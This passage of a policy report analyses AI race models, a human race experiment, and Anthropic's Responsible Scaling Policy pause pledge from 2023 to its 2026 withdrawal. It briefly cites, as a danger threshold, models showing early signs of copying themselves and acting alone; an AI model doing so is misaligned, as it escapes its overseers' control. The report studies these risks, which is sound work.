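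The evidence is best for using theory to organise what experts know about issues where many actors bargain over how much of something to have. In the CIA evaluation, theory made forecasts more precise. In the EU data, simulated bargaining added accuracy mainly when someone had estimated how stubborn each participant was. The audit bill is such an issue, at least until legislators have to vote on a fixed text. If the only texts before them stand at 20 and 60, they cannot pass the law that a forecast of 43 describes.

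Theory helped much less when forecasters had to say which of several distinct actions a party would take. The lab with the dangerous model faces such a choice. Placing its four options on a line from full release to stopping work and averaging the managers' positions could mislead an analyst. If one manager wants to release the model and another wants to stop work on it, the average might fall on "restrict", which both may reject. For choices like these, Green's results favour looking up how similar cases ended or having people act out the decision.

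## Models and experiments on the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report from Oxford (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models the claim that rivalry makes AI developers cut safety. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the forecasting scholar J. Scott Armstrong.) In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing to a successful rival, and at an enmity of 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. In one case, enmity is 1, capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. In equilibrium, two teams then both choose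 a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If enmity is halved, two teams both choose complete safety.

This model gives a single answer for each setting of its inputs, so the structure determines the choice. But a forecaster would need numbers for enmity and for how much speed a real team gains by neglecting safety. Armstrong and colleagues supplied neither and claimed only that a simple model was enough for useful insights. Later modellers changed the assumptions and found that rivals may also hold back, or that the same incentives can support either racing or restraint.

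### A race that people can play

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) presents a race simple enough to solve mathematically and to run with paid volunteers. Two players, each representing a company, simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Each player earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. When they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The player who has gone furthest wins a prize of 100 points, which is split equally if they tie.

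Choosing Unsafe earns a player more in every round, whatever the other player does. At the end, a setback may make a player lose everything, including the prize, but only if that player won or tied. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a *maximum risk* that the experimenters set. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20% chance of losing everything.

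The simplest strategies are to choose Safe every round or Unsafe every round. The table gives a player's average total over nine rounds for each combination of these strategies, where *m* is the maximum risk.

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| **Always Unsafe** | (1 − *m*) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = (1 − *m*) × 121.6 | (1 − *m*) × (50 + 9 × 2) = (1 − *m*) × 68 |

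Against a Safe rival, a Safe player gets 59 and an Unsafe player gets (1 − *m*) × 121.6, so Safe is the better reply when *m* exceeds 1 − 59/121.6, or about 0.515. Against an Unsafe rival, a Safe player gets 5.4 and an Unsafe player gets (1 − *m*) × 68, so Safe is the better reply when *m* exceeds 1 − 5.4/68, or about 0.921.

Both players choosing Unsafe is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk is below 0.515, and both choosing Safe is the only one if it is above 0.921. Between those values both are equilibria, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one the players reach, as with the careful and fast labs in the earlier example. From about 0.132 to 0.515, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both players choose Unsafe even though they would earn more if both chose Safe.

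Even in the middle range, the payoffs determine how much the players have to trust each other. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player should choose Safe only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. At a maximum risk of 90%, a 3% likelihood is enough. "Both Unsafe" is still an equilibrium at 90%, but it requires each side to be almost certain that the other will choose Unsafe.

The middle range also depends on limiting the players to two strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han added two others that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these added, "Always Safe" is not an equilibrium at any of the maximum risks they studied (10%, 60% and 90%), because a rival can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a rival who does this has a 6.7% chance of a setback and earns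 about 103 points on average instead of 59.

With all four strategies available, both players choose Unsafe throughout in every equilibrium at 10% and 60% risk. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and then copy each other, so both choose Safe throughout. This is partly due to a quirk in the rules that keeps a player who starts Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival half a step behind for the whole race. At such a high risk, it is better to lose than to win.

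At 60%, mutual safety is possible in the two-strategy game but not in the four-strategy game, even though the prize and risks are the same. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which strategies the players are considering as well as what they stand to gain.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Each pair played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Every 100 points were worth £2. Before the race, the researchers measured participants' appetite for risk by having them choose one of six gambles. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onward.

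The researchers preregistered two main predictions: players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and their appetite for risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels, which fits poorly with both versions of the theory. In the two-strategy game, players needed far less trust in their rivals to choose Safe at 90% than at 60%, so more of them should have done so. In the four-strategy game, nearly everyone should have chosen Unsafe at 60% and Safe at 90%.

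The researchers added the 10% condition after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. Players in this condition chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than players in the other two conditions. But they joined the study later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant.

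The paper's title comes from exploratory findings, patterns the researchers looked for after the predictions they had registered in advance failed. The clearest pattern was copying. In one regression, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The evidence was weaker in the registered form of the analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline. The estimated effect was less than half as large as in the comparable main regression and narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs who were reckless throughout.

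Being behind also changed play, but the effect was less simple than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This estimate is barely significant at the 5% level, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment is suggestive evidence that careful players become less careful when they fall behind, but it doesn't show that players who are behind generally take more risks.

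These findings don't make individual choices easy to predict. Across all conditions, players chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. A forecaster who put 58% on Unsafe every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Knowing the rival's last move and the gap between the players would have helped somewhat, but most of the variation from round to round remained unexplained.

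Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of a population whose members tend to adopt strategies that earn more. It reproduces the broad differences between the conditions, but it fits best when this tendency is very weak. In the fitted version, a member who compares their strategy with one that earns 50 points more switches only 62% of the time. A model with that much randomness can describe what many players do on average, but it is little use for predicting what any one of them will do.

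How far the results apply to AI companies is also uncertain. The players were online volunteers competing for a few pounds. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play the same game. A setback in the game hurts only the player who suffers it, whereas the AI disasters people worry about would hurt the losers of the race too. Two newer models assume this shared harm.

### When self-interest favours a pause

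*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of two states to dispute a common argument against a moratorium on *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work. Critics of a moratorium often argue that no state would stop while its rival continued. In the model, each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, with ruinous results for both states. A state that pauses avoids this risk but is less likely to win.

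The result depends mainly on how bad a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe victory at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to it. Their model allows a catastrophe to be many times worse than losing to the most hated rival, which was the upper limit in the 2013 model, and this gives even a selfish state a reason to pause.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas give thresholds for when states race or pause. Suppose two equally capable states are in a race where the loser gets nothing and capability largely decides the winner. Both race if they consider a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and both pause if they consider it more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those thresholds, in a range the paper calls "Trust", each state does what it expects the other to do.

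Measuring one state's lead can make the model's prediction definite. Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning when both follow the same policy. It will pause, whatever its rival does, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The weaker state will keep racing against a paused leader until that ratio reaches 3.6. If both states put the ratio at 3, the leader pauses and the weaker state races. If the states were equal, the model would allow either a joint pause or a race at the same ratio.

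Outsiders can estimate the lead from computing power, research output and the size of the economy, but the probability of catastrophe is much harder to estimate. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, but noted that median forecasts of human extinction are often nearer 5%. With 5%, the thresholds for equal states move from 1.6 and 8.9 to 2.9 and 5.2. Two governments that consider a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe victory is good could agree to pause at 15% but would certainly race at 5%.

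A government's choice depends on how bad its leaders believe a catastrophe would be, and nobody has measured that either. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is rising, citing public letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the new government safety institutes. This evidence may show that it is rising, but not whether leaders in Washington or Beijing put it at 1 or at 3. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

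The model's definition of a pause also makes pausing attractive. When both states pause, one still wins the race safely, and neither loses anything from the delay itself. Such a pause is closer to an agreement to develop superintelligence slowly than to a ban that might leave both without it. It also differs from the temporary training pauses that labs announced in 2026, because each state chooses once for the whole race.

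### When rivals can watch and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that continually choose how fast to advance their AI, from a standstill to full speed. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger until the better firm's AI goes beyond the limits of that knowledge. Both firms then risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Pacing* means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

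The result depends on four quantities. Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits, *b* the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed at which safety knowledge advances, as a fraction of full speed. The fourth is the *hazard*, the rate at which disaster strikes while AI is ahead of safety. The reasoning is simplest when the hazard is constant.

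If two firms race forever, each progresses faster by 1 − *g* than if both pace forever. Each gains from its own extra progress and loses from its rival's, so profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). If the hazard is below that figure, racing is worth the risk, and lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium.

A firm that expects its rival to race no matter what would lose growth of (1 − *g*)*a* by slowing down alone, and would still suffer from the rival's progress. It will therefore keep racing until the hazard exceeds the higher threshold of (1 − *g*)*a*. Between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria, even though both firms would earn more by pacing.

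Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 50% a year, *b* is 40% a year and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. The thresholds are then hazards of 5% and 25% a year. If the hazard is 10%, each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace, and race if it expects the other to race. The distance between the thresholds is (1 − *g*)*b*, so the range in which payoffs don't determine the outcome widens as a rival's progress hurts more.

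Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models secret until they deploy them. Such a firm can pretend to pace while racing in private. If it deploys models six months after developing them, and working safely halves a firm's speed, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In most of the range where both pacing and racing are possible, pacing survives only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for placing independent evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, inside the labs. Monitoring makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay.

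Armstrong and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about information. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when both teams learn each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Their teams choose only once, so they can't use the information to punish cheating or reward restraint, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms can. Whether openness makes a race safer therefore depends on whether rivals have time to respond to what they see.

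Some of the inputs to this model are measurable. Labs know how long they keep a model before releasing it, and an evaluator with access could confirm the dates. Analysts could estimate *a* and *b* from how revenue and market share change after a launch, though isolating the effect of one launch would be hard. Measuring the speed of safety knowledge would require a common scale for capability and safety, which does not exist. The hazard is as uncertain here as in the model of two states. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety knowledge advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. If firms that slow down put the freed computers and staff into safety research, pacing should be more attractive than the model implies.

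### A forecast or a map of conditions

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents the most fully quantified model of a race between labs. In the model, three labs advance from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. This takes 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research.

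Gan took the 18 months, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the strength of competition until the labs in the model chose to spend half their computing power on research, as the scenario required. The model can help explain why labs might race that fast, but it isn't evidence that they will. Gan writes that the numbers "describe a scenario" and are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe.

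The model makes one prediction that events could contradict. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its own speed and doesn't change what a lab gains by going faster. Testing this prediction would require defining "slow" in advance.

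Forecasting what a particular actor will choose is harder, and Roussel and colleagues do not attempt it. Their framework only identifies the equilibria and, they write, "does not make claims about what strategy the other player will play".

The models therefore show how behavior depends on conditions, which is useful if someone can tell which conditions the actors face. Where only one equilibrium exists, the models give a prediction, and where two exist, they show which facts might decide between them, such as a growing lead or a rival's visible restraint. But the volunteers in the experiment behaved much the same at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, where the four-strategy game gave opposite predictions. A forecaster should therefore not be too confident, even when there is only one equilibrium.

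The models also leave out some of the most important options. An actor picks a speed, a level of safety, or one of two extremes. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, in which a state continues development with more attention to safety, but they have not worked it out. No actor in these models can sell a restricted product to vetted customers, so they can't predict whether the lab with the dangerous AI system will restrict access to it or delay its release.

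## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

When several options fit an actor's incentives, a forecaster can look at what the actor has promised to do. A *stated commitment* is a public promise by a lab or government about what it will do under given conditions. If labs keep such promises, forecasters can use them to predict what labs will choose and need much less theory. The best-documented example comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. In September 2023, it promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 and had never paused because of it.

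### The wording of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which links a model's capabilities to the safeguards the company must have. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic's models were then at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and act alone. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

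In the central sentence, set in bold on the second page, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build models faster than it could meet their safety requirements. The "and/or" reflects two kinds of safeguard. The company needed containment measures, mainly protection against theft, before training a dangerous model further, and deployment measures before letting anyone use one.

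Anthropic also described how a pause would begin and end. Staff would test a model for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power behind it had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered that warning before the safeguards were ready, training would stop. To end the pause, staff could either show that the test had been too strict and write a better one, or wait until the safeguards were ready. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It added in a footnote that dangerous models from other companies would not make its own acceptable.

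The promise was precise about what would trigger a pause, but Anthropic's board of directors could amend any of it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. The 2023 text gave the trustees no veto, though it required Anthropic to publish any change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be small and could imagine a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

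### Tied to the mast

Anthropic said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, that it was adopting the RSP "unilaterally", and it called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Some employees were more emphatic, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected several of their remarks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When a critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were very clear and quoted the bold sentence. Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast.

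They were alluding to Ulysses, whose sailors tied him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The comparison makes the policy sound more binding than it was, because Ulysses had ordered his crew to ignore him if he begged for release, whereas Anthropic's board could change the policy whenever it chose. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 revision, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily think the promise was binding, but points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it.

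Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Habryka opened a *prediction market* on the question, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs and read the price as a probability. By April 2026, the price had fallen to about 0%. Others say they never expected a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, said he had never trusted the RSP at all. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, say they had already thought a pause unlikely. The sceptics were right, but these are recollections from after the event, without dates or probabilities.

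There was an earlier warning in the policy's second version, from October 2024, which added a clause about competitors. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the risk. It would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. This exception was much broader than the 2023 one for a rogue-state emergency.

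Anthropic also loosened smaller commitments. It changed the interval between regular tests from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated level 3 protections, it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It also tightened the policy by adding some thresholds. In the March edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

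Allison's rule about routine is that an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it does today. Anthropic had regularly revised its policy and had never paused under it, so a forecaster following the rule would have had reason to expect another revision, but little reason to expect Anthropic to remove the central promise.

### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind. The policy now has one list of what the company will do regardless of others and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the measures on the industry list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Many people had understood the old policy to require that future models be protected against theft by the strongest state-backed hackers,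 but that protection is now on the industry list.

Anthropic kept its level 3 protections in operation, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also kept a senior employee responsible for the policy and a channel for anonymous complaints. The board still approves changes to the policy in consultation with the trust.

The main additions concern disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. If its argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies are creating anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Outsiders must review a Risk Report only if it covers an exceptionally capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public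 goals for safety work, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay under two conditions. The first is that it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

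The second condition applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protections, delaying until it can do so.

Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, where a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest competitive disadvantage and the 2023 promise would have mattered most. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader can find it worthwhile to pause even if its rival continues, so Anthropic has kept its promise for a situation in which self-interest might already favour restraint. Amodei has said that leading American labs are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). If a lead that short doesn't count as significant, the first condition may rarely apply.

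### The case for withdrawing it

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, since the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quoted an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

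Karnofsky's second reason concerns honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop for years, because he saw no other way to protect the model from state hackers in time. This gave staff a reason to conclude that the threshold had not been crossed. A Risk Report with no automatic penalty should be easier to write candidly. He also thinks that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

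He doubts that the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But each player in a prisoner's dilemma also gains by exploiting the other's restraint. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if those companies would rather everyone paused than everyone raced, and their willingness to exploit a pause doesn't show whether they would.

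Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change instead of quietly breaking the promise later, but he objects that people had relied on the promise. Some had decided whether to work for the company or support it partly because of what its employees said, and Anthropic benefited from their trust. Habryka thinks the old RSP was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz also notes that the 2024 clause allowed Anthropic to relax its commitment only if somebody else reached the danger threshold first and Anthropic's own contribution was small, whereas the new terms allow Anthropic to get there first.

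Other critics argue that a commitment should not be judged by whether a pause would be wise once the race is under way. A credible promise to retaliate can prevent a nuclear attack, even though retaliating after one may achieve nothing. On this view, a firm promise to pause might have persuaded other labs to promise the same, but by 2026 it was too late to test this. The argument is sound in theory, but it works only if rivals believe the promise and respond with restraint. Karnofsky's description of the companies close behind suggests that at least some would not show restraint.

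Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, kept it and used the competitor clause to avoid pausing, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option because the second would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its own models added. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy it, since eleven had adopted similar frameworks. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

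### Why theory expected little from the promise

*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and isn't bound by. It can still be believable. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can usually trust each other's hand signals, because neither wants a collision. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) distinguishes two properties that make such statements believable. A statement is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once others believed it, and *self-signalling* if the speaker would want others to believe it only when it is true.

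The careful-or-fast game from the beginning of this report shows the difference. Suppose Lab A promises to be careful, and Lab B believes it and is careful too. Lab A then gets 4 from being careful and 3 from being fast, so the promise is self-committing. But if Lab A secretly plans to be fast, it gets 3 against a careful rival and 2 against a fast one. Lab A therefore wants Lab B to believe the promise whether or not it is true, so the promise isn't self-signalling and Lab B learns little from it. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the promise isn't even self-committing.

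A *costly signal* is a statement or act that would harm an actor who did not mean it. It is more informative when insincere actors send it much less often than sincere ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of labs would pause even at a great loss to themselves. If 90% of those labs publish a pledge to pause, and so do 60% of the others, a pledge raises the probability that a particular lab would pause from 20% to only 27%. If a false pledge were so damaging that only 10% of the others published one, a pledge would raise the probability to 69%.

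Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (2023) apply this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They distinguish four kinds of cost. An actor can tie its hands, so that it incurs a cost if it goes back on its word. It can also incur a sunk cost at the outset, a cost spread over time, or an initial cost that it can partly recover later.

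The RSP combined several of these. The pause pledge tied Anthropic's hands only loosely, because the penalty for breaking it was mostly embarrassment and lost trust. The level 3 protections imposed immediate and continuing burdens, including work across many teams and complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Anthropic kept those protections in version 3.0 and dropped the pledge. One case can't establish a rule, but a forecaster in 2023 would have done well to give more weight to the burdens Anthropic was already bearing than to what it said it would give up later.

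Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people sometimes gain by giving up their freedom to choose. He counted the right to be sued among a company's legal privileges, because it lets the company make promises that others will rely on. The 2023 RSP gave outsiders no comparable way to hold Anthropic to its promise. Schelling also observed that a successful promise, unlike a successful threat, has to be carried out. A pledge to pause therefore requires a sacrifice just when others want to rely on it.

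The power to amend made this worse. Suppose a lab would lose 10 units of value by pausing, 12 by openly breaking its promise, and 4 by amending the promise beforehand. The lab would pause if it had only the first two options, but being able to amend the promise lets it avoid the pause. Karnofsky says he began pushing for Anthropic's new version in February 2025 and needed a year, but a year of internal argument is much less harmful than the years of lost progress he feared from a pause.

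Theory therefore gave good reason to doubt that Anthropic would pause alone for long, but it was much less useful for predicting what the company would do instead. Besides pausing, Anthropic had three options as a model approached a threshold. It could finish the safeguards in time, invoke an exception or amend the policy. It finished the level 3 safeguards in 2025 and amended the policy in 2026, when the safeguards for later levels looked out of reach.

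Readers of the promise could have predicted fairly well what Anthropic would work on, but not whether it would stop. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse for weapons without something like the RSP. He is not a neutral witness, but the company did activate level 3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low, even though it had no proof that the risk was high.

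### Promises that depend on rivals

A *conditional commitment* takes the form "I will if you will". It is easier to keep than an unconditional promise, and so easier to believe, provided each side can see what the others are doing. OpenAI included a weaker condition in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

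| Policy | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals change this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Only an extreme emergency loosens the rules |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause training or delay release | May relax if a rival reaches a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Delay release, and at the highest risk level hold back development too | May relax if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
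| Anthropic, 2026 | No general promise to delay | Will delay if it has a significant lead, or if its rivals are safe and it has yet to match them |

OpenAI's trigger is easier to check than Anthropic's 2024 clause, because outsiders can see when a rival releases a system but not when a rival is about to cross a threshold. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether the rival's system is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable.

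In the first three policies, restraint is the default, but a rival's behaviour can remove it. Williams and Freund point out that in the fourth, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and adds more only if others do or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements would produce similar choices if everyone knew exactly what everyone else was doing. But the industry is secretive, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. When it is unsure about its rivals, the fourth policy leaves it free to continue, whereas the earlier ones kept the duty to pause in place.

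The requirement that all relevant competitors be safe is also hard to meet. If there are four of them, and each independently has a 70% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four meet it is only 24%. Conditional promises don't ensure that anyone moves first, either. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs willing to pace together may still race if each expects the others to race.

Better monitoring would make such promises more useful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and said it would help build the systems needed to make that option credible. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

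### Sixteen companies and the White House

A single company's promise is a small sample, so it helps to look at a broader study. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and co-authors (2025) scored 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, beginning in July 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 indicators and based the scores on what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft was 17%.

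The study measured public evidence that companies had kept their promises, so 52% is not a base rate for how often they keep them. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would score badly, and firms have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. A company could also score well by thoroughly documenting poor work. The gap between OpenAI and Apple does show that companies that signed the same commitments did not disclose the same things, so the signature alone predicted little even about disclosure.

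The indicators also don't measure how labs act under pressure. Publishing a report on a model's dangers takes some staff time and may embarrass the company. Holding back a finished model while a rival sells a similar one could cost the company a large part of its revenue. A high disclosure score is therefore weak evidence that a lab would pause. To estimate how often companies keep expensive promises, a researcher would need cases in which such a promise had come due.

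### Would a lab pause only if it wanted to anyway?

Some defenders of version 3.0 went further, arguing that no leading lab was likely to pause just because a policy like the 2023 RSP required it. If a lab did pause, it would be because its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, for the same reasons that had led them to write the policy. A promise would then be useful as evidence of what the leaders care about, but it would give them no additional reason to pause.

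Nobody can refute this claim if it is stated loosely. If a lab's leaders pause because they fear losing their staff's trust, one can always say that, all things considered, they wanted to pause. A fair test has to define "wanted to anyway" as meaning that the lab would have paused even without the promise.

The withdrawal of the RSP pledge is some evidence for the claim. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and that he thought slowing down to meet the old requirements would be a bad idea. The promise was about to conflict with that preference, and the company changed the promise. But it did so before any model had made it choose between the two, so we don't know what it would have done with the old promise still in force.

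A lab would provide evidence against the claim if it paused after its leaders had said on record, before the decision, that they thought the pause unwise. The promise would have to be in force, the lab would have to confirm that the promise's conditions had been met, and the pause would have to last long enough for the lab to lose customers or its position. The evidence would be stronger if a similar lab that had made no promise kept going. If the lab instead amends its policy shortly before the conditions are met, or finds an exception, that supports the claim. A pause that the leaders favoured from the start is consistent with both views.

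Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to use its competitors as an excuse not to pause. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever makes a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Such a pause would show that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices, but not that its promises cause it to make them. He trusts a stand that a lab takes now, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, more than a promise to take one later.

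Anthropic's delays in 2026 don't settle the question either. It paused some training for several weeks in the summer, and in November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. But by then the 2023 pledge was no longer in force, and Anthropic's shares rose on the November news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

The promise about a significant lead could be a better test, because an appendix on competitors was still part of the policy in version 3.4, from July 2026. For this test to apply, Anthropic would have to announce that it had a highly capable model, that no competitor was close and that it could not yet show the risk to be contained. Forecasters could then ask whether it would delay for at least three months and cite the appendix as the reason. They should decide in advance how to count an amendment, because the policy's wording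 could change before the question closes. Anthropic published three new versions in April and May 2026 alone.

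## The training pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. By the end of August, Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, had each stopped part of their training for safety reasons, and both went further in the autumn. Forecasters had published probabilities for such a pause long before, so readers can compare those probabilities with what the labs did.

### The odds beforehand

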